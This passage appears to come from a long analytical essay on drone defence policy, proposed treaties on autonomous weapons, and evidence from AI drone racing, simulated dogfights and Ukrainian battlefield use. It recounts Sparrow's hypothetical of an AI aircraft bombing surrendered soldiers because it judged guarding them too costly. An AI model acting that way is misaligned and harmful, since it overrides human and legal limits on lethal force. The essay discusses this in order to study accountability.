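The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth set up in 2025 to lead the defence against small drones. Where testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give temporary approval while the paperwork continues. These rules probably make it easier to approve a request than to reject it. That should do little harm if the request is for a passive sensor, but it could matter more for a jammer near an airport. The Pentagon said that the existing rules on when troops may use counter-drone systems still apply.

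One of the principles, which Steckler would welcome, is that buying or delivering a system doesn't count as success until operators have the people, training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

In the corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The policy accelerates defence but doesn't put it first, because the Pentagon is also buying attack drones in large numbers.

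European governments have put more weight on joint protection. Germany launched the European Sky Shield Initiative in 2022 so that countries could buy air defences together. After around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the European Commission proposed the European Drone Defence Initiative, a shared network to detect, track and stop drones. The Commission's October 2025 roadmap aimed for initial capacity by the end of 2026 and full capacity a year later. The Commission also wanted the initiative to include drones for precision strikes on ground targets, so even this plan was not purely defensive.

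### Interceptors and attack drones share their technology

An interceptor drone has to pick out a moving object, track it and steer into it, and so does a drone that attacks a lorry. A government that pays for better interceptors may therefore be paying for better attack drones too, even if it doesn't intend to. Robert Jervis, whose account of the security dilemma Scharre uses, thought the severity of the dilemma depended heavily on whether states could tell attack from defence.

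Companies and governments already handle offensive and defensive drones together. Steckler notes that Eric Schmidt's companies make interceptors, fixed-wing attack drones and small quadcopters that pilots steer by video, and that these have flown thousands of offensive and defensive missions. The Pentagon's manager of unmanned systems covers both types. The purpose of a mission can be unclear even when the type of machine is obvious. Steckler asks whether a Ukrainian unit that attacks to push back Russian troops is acting offensively or defensively.

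Supporters of defence first can reply that not all interceptor technology carries over to attack drones. An interceptor usually has to detect its target against the sky, while an attack drone may have to find a lorry under trees. An interceptor that relies on a separate radar to get close to its target would also be a poor weapon for attacking a supply road.

Attackers already have much of what they need. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for about $300 each, and Russia gets Nvidia processors for its drones through grey-market suppliers. A government that gave up research on interceptors would hardly slow anybody's attack drones and would leave its own towns exposed. It could also favour defences that share less technology with attack drones, such as nets, listening posts and spare transformers for the power grid. The shared technology is a good reason to doubt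 that research on defence will stay defensive, but a weaker reason not to buy the defences.

### A shield can make it safer to strike

A country that can stop most of an enemy's retaliation has less to fear from attacking first, so defences that are harmless in themselves may still make an attack more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union took this risk seriously enough to limit their own missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

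Suppose Red and Blue have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and Red has a shield that can stop 80. If Blue attacks first with everything, 920 warheads get through and the shield has made almost no difference. If Red attacks first and destroys nine-tenths of Blue's force, Blue can reply with only 100 warheads, of which 20 get through. A limited shield therefore protects a country far better if that country strikes first. Because Blue can work this out too, it has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons in a crisis, and to build more of them in peacetime.

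In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin could not see why anyone would object to weapons that protect people, but his government later changed its position and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. According to the treaty's preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. Each country could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, until an amendment in 1974 cut this to one site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

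With drones, the equivalent worry is that a government with good defences could bomb a neighbour's refineries and expect little retaliation. The war with Iran offers some evidence on both sides. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Steckler calls the THAAD missile defence system critical to protecting US and partner forces in the region, so defences helped the United States keep attacking. But the Pentagon had turned down a Ukrainian offer of help against Iranian drones and later had to ask for it. It seems to have gone to war without a good defence against cheap drones, so that weakness did not deter it.

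The nuclear argument also depends on how destructive retaliation would be, and twenty Shaheds could not wreck a country the way twenty nuclear warheads could. Few governments rely on drones alone to deter an attack, so a defence against drones weakens a rival's deterrent less than a defence against nuclear missiles would. Where drone attacks have already begun, as in Ukraine, leaving cities exposed for the sake of stability would make little sense.

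What a defence protects also matters. The treaty allowed each side to protect a field of its own missiles, because a country whose weapons can survive a first strike has less reason to fire early. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to attack bases housing bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Better drone defences at such bases, in any nuclear-armed country, would probably make a crisis safer for a similar reason.

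Buterin's preference for decentralised defences suggests another reply. If interceptors are cheap enough for any country to build, no country will be the only one protected when it attacks. Shelters and spare transformers are even easier to share and cannot be used as weapons, though a country that can withstand retaliation may feel freer to provoke it.

The objection is strongest against a country that has both good defences and a large attack force. The Pentagon is trying to buy both. Faster approval of counter-drone systems is unlikely to reassure a government in Beijing or Tehran that also sees plans for more than 200,000 American drones, most of them for attack.

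## The case for binding international limits

Building defences first would still leave every government free to build weapons that seek out and attack people. Supporters of a treaty want to ban such weapons. They include the Red Cross, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies. By 2025 more than 120 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). When the November 2026 Geneva conference ended without a commitment to a treaty, Tegmark complained that killer robots "are already here", as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reported.

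### What a treaty would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they will do. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but they could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. Users would have to limit how long and where the weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

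The Stop Killer Robots campaign makes similar demands in *Our policies*. It would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate. It would also ban weapons that target humans, "even when used with human control", and regulate the rest.

Under the ICRC's rules, a ship far out at sea could keep its Phalanx gun. A weapon that searches an empty road for tanks might be legal, but one that searches for lorries, which aren't military by nature, probably wouldn't be. A weapon that searches for soldiers would be illegal. The ban wouldn't cover a drone that only finishes the dive onto a soldier whom a pilot has marked, or an interceptor that a crew sends after a particular Shahed, so a great deal of drone warfare could continue. An air defence system that chose its own targets above a city would be harder to fit within the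 rules, because there are civilians below.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects follows the history of landmines. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off, but anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. The ICRC also points to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, adopted before any army had fielded them. Armies already use autonomous weapons, so landmines are probably the better comparison. Mine casualties have fallen greatly since the ban, but some military powers won't give up their mines before their rivals do.

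Some governments argue that existing law is enough. The ICRC partly agrees, since it derives most of its proposed limits from that law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. But it wants a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules require. Stop Killer Robots (2026) acknowledged that the expert group in Geneva has not been discussing a ban on weapons that target people, so a treaty might still leave out what campaigners want most.

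### Nobody may be responsible for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), asked whom to put on trial if an AI-controlled aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. In his example nothing has malfunctioned. The system detected the surrender and bombed the soldiers anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

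Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks that killing people without such responsibility treats them like vermin. The programmers may not be responsible, because they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience they cannot foresee everything it will do. The officer who sent it seems responsible, as an artillery officer is for shells that land off target, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less the officer's orders determine what happens, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer.

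Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control them but are too young to be held responsible. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like these, where no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm done.

The best reply is that the commander who gave the order stays responsible. Commanders can already be liable for unreasonably failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports that the law professor Duncan Hollis argues that states and their representatives could be held similarly responsible for deploying robots that violate human rights. It reports that his colleague Peter Margulies takes much the same view of commanders. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, insists that a human always makes the decision to launch an attack and remains accountable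 for it.

This reply mostly works for narrow AI. Sparrow was imagining machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. A drone that compares camera images with a stored profile of a tank has neither, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to artillery. If the drone hits a school bus, investigators can ask whether the officer knew its error rate and kept it away from roads that buses use.

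There is still a practical gap, because a criminal conviction usually requires proof that somebody intended the harm or ignored a serious risk. If a weapon picks the wrong target once in 200 attacks, and an officer who followed every rule sends it on the attack that kills a family, a court might find nobody guilty. But this can happen with artillery too, so it seems a better argument for strict testing and compensation than for thinking the weapon wrong in itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues more broadly that Sparrow's reasoning is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

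### A machine should not decide a death

Many supporters of a treaty would object even if an officer were accountable for every death and the machine never misidentified its target. The philosopher Peter Asaro distinguishes whether a machine could apply the laws of war acceptably from whether it ought to decide who dies. He thinks killing is legitimate only if a person has made an informed decision about the lives at stake, and that otherwise it risks being arbitrary, however good the software is.

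Stop Killer Robots argues that a weapon that uses sensors to find people denies their dignity by treating them as data points, and that no machine can recognise a person as human or understand what it means to end a life. The ICRC also considers it ethically unacceptable for such weapons to target people, although its main legal argument is that a soldier may surrender or be wounded just before the strike.

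Critics answer that ordinary weapons also fail this test. A gunner who shells a treeline knows nothing about the people in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that other weapons also offend against dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

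Asaro's side can reply that the gunner has at least decided to shell that treeline at that moment, whereas nobody makes even that decision when an autonomous weapon attacks. This is a real difference, but nobody makes that decision when an anti-personnel mine explodes either, and states banned those mines mainly because they explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them.

Autonomous weapons may also affect the people who use them. One philosopher argued in 2022 that robots would spare young men and women the "moral burden" of war, according to Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons*. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that losing that burden is dangerous because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. Ronald Arkin would say that strong feelings also make soldiers commit crimes. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

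Someone who cares only about how many innocent people die has little reason to accept the dignity argument if machines make fewer mistakes. The ICRC doubts that advanced technology helps civilians, because the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have caused widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for them. That is a reason to be cautious about promises of precision, but it doesn't show what the same armies would have done with older weapons.

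### One person could attack on a mass scale

When Human Rights Watch first asked Russell (2022) for his support, he suggested a code of conduct telling computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. His best-known argument is that one person can launch as many drones as he or she can buy if the drones find their own victims. A massacre with piloted drones needs many willing pilots, some of whom may refuse.

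In 2015, Russell and thousands of other researchers signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned that such weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and well suited to selectively killing a particular ethnic group, which a nuclear bomb cannot do.

According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), special-purpose chips could shrink these weapons to an estimated few centimetres across, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which is enough to give each weapon a cube of space about four centimetres wide. The estimate is therefore possible only if the weapons are packed very tightly.

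The million-drone attack has practical problems. A drone that small could probably carry a few grams of explosive for only a few minutes, and a closed window might stop it. According to the 2022 article itself, full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across. The Fourth Law charges $300 for a guidance module, so guidance alone for a million drones would cost $300 million. Mass production would lower the price, but for now the attack looks feasible for a government rather than a lone fanatic.

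The argument holds for far fewer than a million drones. The introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with around 1,000 autonomous drones a night. Those drones would have compared camera images with stored maps to find a place. A thousand drones that searched for people instead could kill hundreds in a crowded city.

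### Cheap designs will reach armed groups

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office warned in November 2026 that weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. This is plausible because a militia could try to obtain parts like the Nvidia chip in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The chip was a commercial product that Nvidia did not design for weapons, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026).

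A treaty binds governments, but a group prepared to massacre civilians will ignore it. Help Net Security, which favours limits rather than a complete ban, concedes that a global policy would not by itself stop even unethical governments.

Supporters reasonably answer that building ten weapons is much easier than building ten thousand. A few skilled people can convert hobby drones, but large numbers require factories, and armed groups often get factory-made weapons that governments have supplied or lost. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that states have a duty to keep potentially lethal weapons from unauthorised users, and that banning autonomous weapons that target people would be the most effective way to do so, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. The World Economic Forum article also proposes controls,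 partly modelled on those for nuclear materials, to stop groups from converting civilian products in very large numbers.

Binding limits on these weapons would be hard to design because farmers and film crews buy drones too, and anyone can copy guidance software once it leaks. A treaty would probably slow the spread of finished weapons more than the spread of the knowledge needed to make them.

### Separate rules for systems that learn

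The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could be narrow or very broad. The ICRC says that weapons using machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, and it is especially worried about weapons that change after launch. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example of what states should prohibit, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A strict reading might rule out an autonomous air defence system with a trained image recogniser, even if it attacked only drones.

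Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, agree that learned systems need rules of their own, but would regulate them differently. They want separate rules because learned systems fail in ways that older automatic weapons don't. A learned system is hard to check, it can fail in surroundings that look ordinary to a person, and its performance can drift after delivery. For example, developers might train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe and adjust it for those tests, then discover in a tropical war that the adjustments had made it worse elsewhere.

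They propose special oversight for any system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates these risks, and the learned part must contribute to targeting or to decisions about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy. Human supervision doesn't exempt a system. This would cover Lavender but not landmines, the reverse of the ICRC's definition.

The paper makes five proposals:

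- Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly limit its use for advice on nuclear strategy.
- Develop international standards for testing learned weapons, through a voluntary consortium of states.
- Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- Clarify when civilian data centres, AI models and researchers become lawful military targets.
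- Have universities and companies publish rules that keep civilian AI research separate from military work.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots as seeking a blanket ban, but neither does. Their actual disagreement with the two organisations is mostly about testing. They would prioritise proven performance over explaining how a network reaches its answers, and they want a standing body that can revise its standards, "not a static treaty". Performance testing seems a better way to judge an interceptor, because thousands of trials can show how often it fails even if nobody can read its network. It is less reassuring for a weapon that hunts people, since no set of trials can include every way a person might surrender. Governments would also test their own weapons, and a voluntary body could not make them report the results honestly.

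### What a human order changes

If a person approves each attack, that person has made the decision and can be held responsible for it. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem of responsibility he raises in the short to medium term. He doubts it would last, because faster combat and jammed radio links give armies a reason to drop the approval step. A pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe also makes only part of the decision, particularly if pilots tend to trust the computer too much.

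Setting limits in advance does not fully answer the dignity argument. In the order that allowed two attacks on armoured vehicles along four kilometres of road, the commander chose the limits and can answer for them, and a tank remains a military target from one minute to the next. But the crew inside will die without anyone having decided about them in particular. The ICRC would treat a tank differently from a soldier on foot, and its legal reasoning explains that difference much better than the dignity argument does.

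A commander who allowed a weapon to attack anyone carrying a rifle would still be responsible for its attacks. But the weapon might kill a man who was holding out his rifle to surrender it, without anyone having looked at him first. For this reason, campaigners would ban such weapons even under human control.

Human command does not answer the argument about mass attacks, because in that argument a person orders the attack. A militia leader who sends 500 drones to kill the people of a town is using them under human command. A rule that a person must approve every strike would bring back the need for many operators, but anyone planning a massacre could remove that step from the software.

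## Does better-than-human performance in tests carry over to combat?

The arguments for and against these weapons depend heavily on how often they hit the right target. Machines have beaten some excellent human pilots in races and simulators, which, along with test flights, provide most of the detailed evidence. The figures from the war in Ukraine are much rougher.

### How a racing drone flies itself

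In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show video from a camera on the drone and steer it through a series of gates. An AI-controlled drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. (Some later coverage, including Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, wrongly dates the race to November.)

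Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain in *MonoRace* how they built the system that flew the drone. The organisers supplied the drone itself, which weighed just under a kilogram and carried one forward-facing camera, an Nvidia computer and a sensor that measured acceleration and rotation. It had to fly two laps through eleven gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and the rules banned any outside help with finding its position.

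The camera takes 90 pictures a second. To save time, the software predicts where the next gates should appear and examines only that part of the picture. A neural network then marks the pixels that belong to a gate. The team trained this network mostly on artificial images. They made these by pasting gates onto backgrounds such as warehouses and car parks, then adding blur, noise and changes in lighting.

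Another program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked shape and treats the points where they cross as the gate's corners. It discards corners that are too far from their predicted positions. The software has each gate's size and place on the track, so it can calculate the camera's position from the corners, because a gate looks smaller from farther away and narrower from the side.

This calculation needs at least four corners, but on the fastest successful flight the software found that many in only 963 of 1,620 pictures. The drone fills the gaps with data from its motion sensor. A Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to more reliable measurements, combines the camera and motion-sensor data into a single estimate of position, speed and tilt.

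The motion sensor caused several crashes. It can measure accelerations up to 16 times gravity, but hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit, which sometimes made its readings wildly wrong. The team therefore had the software calculate the expected acceleration from the motor speeds and use that figure whenever the sensor's reading differed from it by too much.

A second, very small neural network takes the drone's estimated state and the location of the next gates and sets the power of the four motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning. In each simulated hundredth of a second, the network earns points for how much closer the drone gets to the next gate. A drone flying straight at the gate at 20 metres a second gets 0.2 metres closer in that time. For the slower, safer versions, the team capped the credit at a chosen speed, so with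 a cap of 10 metres a second the same drone would be credited with only 0.1 metres. The network loses points for crashing, spinning fast, passing through a gate off-centre or pointing the camera away from the next gate.

No simulated drone behaves exactly like a real one, so the team changed the simulated drone on every practice run, often varying its motor strength, air resistance and other properties by as much as 40 or 50%. A network that can fly all these versions has a good chance of flying the real drone too.

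The drone's real finishing times closely matched the simulated ones, but simulation was a less reliable guide to crashes. Although every version finished about 90% of its simulated runs, the one that won the time trial finished only five of its seven real flights. A more cautious version finished 88.4% of 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues explain that their simulator did not properly represent the drone's errors in estimating its position from images. Practice in simulation prepares a machine for the problems its designers included, but good results there can hide problems they left out.

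### Winning and losing in Abu Dhabi

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat champions before the Delft drone did, in 2022, in a result published in 2023. It used a more elaborate camera system than the Delft drone, and its training relied partly on motion capture, in which cameras around a room record the drone's exact position. As TU Delft points out, Swift won in a flight lab. The Delft drone's race in Abu Dhabi was a harder test because outsiders chose the drone, the hall and the course.

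The AI was clearly faster. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, whereas the fastest human run from the semi-finals onwards took 19.14. But in the official results, none of the three champions has a finishing time for the heat he lost, and the AI has none for the final.

The racing drone also had more help than some reports suggest. Its software used known gate positions and relied on the gates' rectangular shape, though Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that it flew without a preloaded map of the course. Bahnam and colleagues note that human pilots can adapt to a differently shaped gate with no training.

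Other AI teams flew the same hardware far more slowly. The drone from the Korean institute KAIST came third in the time trial with a top speed of 43.2 kilometres an hour (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*). The Delft drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour. A human pilot knocked the KAIST drone out in the quarter-finals, and only Delft's software beat world champions that weekend.

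In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI-piloted drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in a best-of-nine racing final. TII's drone had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the AI lead in the early heats, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. They had won four heats each when the AI clipped a gate in the last one and could not recover.

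TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi described two problems that lap times don't show. She said that lighting the drone had not trained for could disrupt its camera, and that disturbances from a nearby drone could affect its sensors until it lost control. Kim also complained about turbulence from the AI drone, but he could recover from a mistake.

AI drones had even more trouble when several flew together. The 2025 Delft drone could not detect other aircraft, and it flew into another team's drone while trying to lap it. When four AI drones took off together before the 2026 final, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

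Developers can train drones to race among unfamiliar opponents, though with limits. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods. In simulated four-drone races, drones trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, because they all chose the same line. Drones trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%, because they had learned the habits of particular partners. The best method trained each drone against many varied opponents, including older versions of itself. These drones completed about 90% of the course on average in four-drone races, but only 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

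In real races, the best version of the AI beat Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, nearly every time. Schaepper flew the whole course without trouble when alone, but in one-against-one races he completed only 53% of it on average, apparently because he took more risks to catch up. So pressure can hurt human performance too. But the AI drones got their own positions from motion capture and were given the position and speed of every competitor, information an enemy would not provide in combat.

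### From a simulated dogfight to live sensors

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered. In the final on 20 August 2020, Falco, a program from the small company Heron Systems, won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger.

Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, through billions of simulated dogfights against 102 other AI programs that fought in different ways. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Falco received perfect information about both aircraft. In a real fight, a program would have to work out the enemy's position and speed from imperfect sensors, as a pilot does from sensors and eyesight.

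This was less unfair to Banger than it sounds. DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped run the contest, explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that the pilot's virtual-reality headset was intended to show the same information the AI received. It displayed the enemy's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, among other things. But a person has to read such a display while flying, whereas a program takes in all the numbers at once. The trials tested which competitor could make better use of perfect information, but didn't test how well either could gather it.

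The organisers also simplified the shooting. Instead of firing a gun, each side did damage by keeping the other inside an imaginary cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, which is about 16 metres across at the far end, slightly more than the length of an F-16. Falco was extremely good at this precise aiming. It also made head-on attacks and close passes that safety rules forbid in training. Banger thought that those rules, which would not apply in real combat, had given him habits the program could exploit. The setup helped Banger in one respect, because he sat in a chair and did not have to endure the crushing forces of hard turns.

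Unlike Falco, Banger could learn during the contest. In the fifth fight he took the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude. Earlier versions of Falco had flown too low in almost half of the situations in which they were defending, but Heron had already corrected this, and Falco won again. This is decent evidence that Falco could cope with a change of tactics its developers had anticipated. The five fights lasted about ten minutes in total, so Banger had little time to find a tactic they had not anticipated.

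DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which suggests that getting a good simulated pilot to fly safely takes a lot of work. In September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense One (2024) reported that the DARPA programme manager, when asked who won, said the purpose was to show that the agents could be tested safely. The fights are good evidence that AI can manoeuvre a fighter close to another one without an accident, but they don't show that it was better than the human pilot.

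In such flights the target, or the data about it, often exists only in a computer. Tests in April 2026 replaced some of the simulated data with real measurements. The X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked the heat of a T-38, a small training jet, and an AI agent used that data to steer the X-62A into position for an attack. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's account, doesn't give the number of intercepts. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 over eight flights.

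This is an important step because infrared data is noisy and incomplete in ways that Falco never had to handle. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that the aircraft completed the intercepts without switching on a radar, which would have revealed its position. But Lockheed Martin, which built both the agent and the sensor pod, did not publish how many attempts failed or how human pilots performed on the same task. Even if the agent never failed, 27 intercepts are too few to show that it is very reliable. An agent that fails one time in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding 27 times in a row.

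Uncrewed fighters also fired missiles at digital targets, aircraft that existed only as data, in 2026. Such a shot can show that the missile separates cleanly, that the aircraft passes it the right information and that the chain of commands works, whoever gives the order to fire, but not whether the missile would find a real aircraft that was turning away and releasing flares. In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a real jet-powered target drone over Australia, though a target drone is still much easier to shoot down than an enemy aircraft whose pilot is trying to evade the missile.

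### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has also compared how well people and software plan. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), battle managers and AI tools from several companies work on the same sort of simulated problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. Experienced staff then judge whether each plan would work.

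The Air Force said that in the second experiment, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams. It reported that in the third, which included British and Canadian participants, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans, which typically took about 19 minutes to produce.

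If these scores held up in war, they would matter more than faster dogfighting, since a good plan can make many weapons more effective. But the Air Force compared its best machine with typical human teams. Choosing the best of several systems after seeing the results tends to overstate that system's ability. It would be fairer to compare it with the best human team, or to test the same software on new problems.

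The machine's speed is easier to believe than the quality of its plans. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the plans had not been viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that would work badly in the weather. Officers who received hundreds of plans in a few seconds would have trouble catching such errors, and would probably check only the first few plans. Experts scored the plans in the experiments, and an enemy might respond in a way they did not expect.

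### What terminal guidance achieves in Ukraine

The most common wartime use of narrow AI in attack drones is terminal guidance. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), the source of the best-known figures, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones for a target that previously took eight or nine.

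Her figures are based on contacts with Ukrainian developers and soldiers rather than a controlled trial, and other estimates of the starting success rate differ. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% succeeded. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who flew such drones for Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to call off before launch.

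The estimated improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A rise in the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% multiplies hits by 3.5 to 8, whereas a rise from 43% to 75% would multiply them by about 1.7.

The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and 40 of them suffer a fault, lose their link early or find nothing to attack. Human pilots would hit with 20 of the other 60, and guided drones would hit with 45. The module's maker can truthfully advertise a 75% hit rate, while the unit's commander sees hits per 100 launches rise from 20 to 45. Pilots may also save the guided drones for clear days and easy targets, which would make the module look better than it is.

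Much of the gain probably comes from attacks in which jamming has cut the pilot's link, so it doesn't show that the software flies better than a good pilot with a clear view.

### The recovered V2U drones

Russia's V2U is a small one-way attack drone that seems designed to do more without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of recovered V2Us, which Russian forces had been using mainly in the Sumy region. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. It found a camera, storage for images of the terrain and an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese-made board, the Leetop A603. When jamming blocked satellite navigation, the drone could find its way by comparing the ground below with its stored images.

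The racing drones in Abu Dhabi had electronics very similar to the V2U's. Azhari and colleagues list the drones' main computer as a Jetson Orin NX on an A603 board. A computer of this kind can evidently run image recognition fast enough to steer a drone at 100 kilometres an hour, so the Ukrainian account of what the V2U could do is technically plausible.

The wreckage is much weaker evidence of how well the drone performs this task. Investigators can read the label on a processor, and sometimes the software, but they cannot tell from these how many V2Us found a target or how many attacked the wrong thing. The recovered drones are also unrepresentative. A drone that hits its target blows up, so those recovered more or less intact have mostly failed, been jammed or been shot down, and judging the V2U by them would understate how often it succeeds. Russian strike videos would overstate its success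 rate, because nobody publishes videos of failed attacks.

### Why good test results can disappear

One difficulty is that combat involves objects and conditions that were not in the test, even before the enemy adapts. The Delft network had to detect only one kind of gate, and it had the gate's exact dimensions. A drone searching for lorries must recognise many models, including some that are burnt out, covered in netting or half hidden by smoke. Fog and low sun also change how the lorries look, and Al Shehhi's remark was about lighting in an indoor hall.

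The mix of targets can matter as much as their appearance. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones. In a test where half the vehicles are military, 95% of those it flags as military really are. On a road where only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the program is just as accurate, but it flags 19 military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Only 28% of the vehicles it flags are military, so most of its attacks would be mistakes.

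Cheap decoys make it harder for test performance to carry over to combat. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys fooled Russian drone operators and planners, so people are vulnerable too. Evidence that machines fall for more decoys than people do, or that the same trick works on every copy, would count against machines. Drones with identical software may all make the same mistake, whereas pilots can warn each other about a decoy.

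An enemy will also look for ways to fool a system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent several days training a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around it. They then asked eight Marines to reach it without being detected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human sentry would have noticed a cardboard box approaching, but the system had learned only what walking people looked like.

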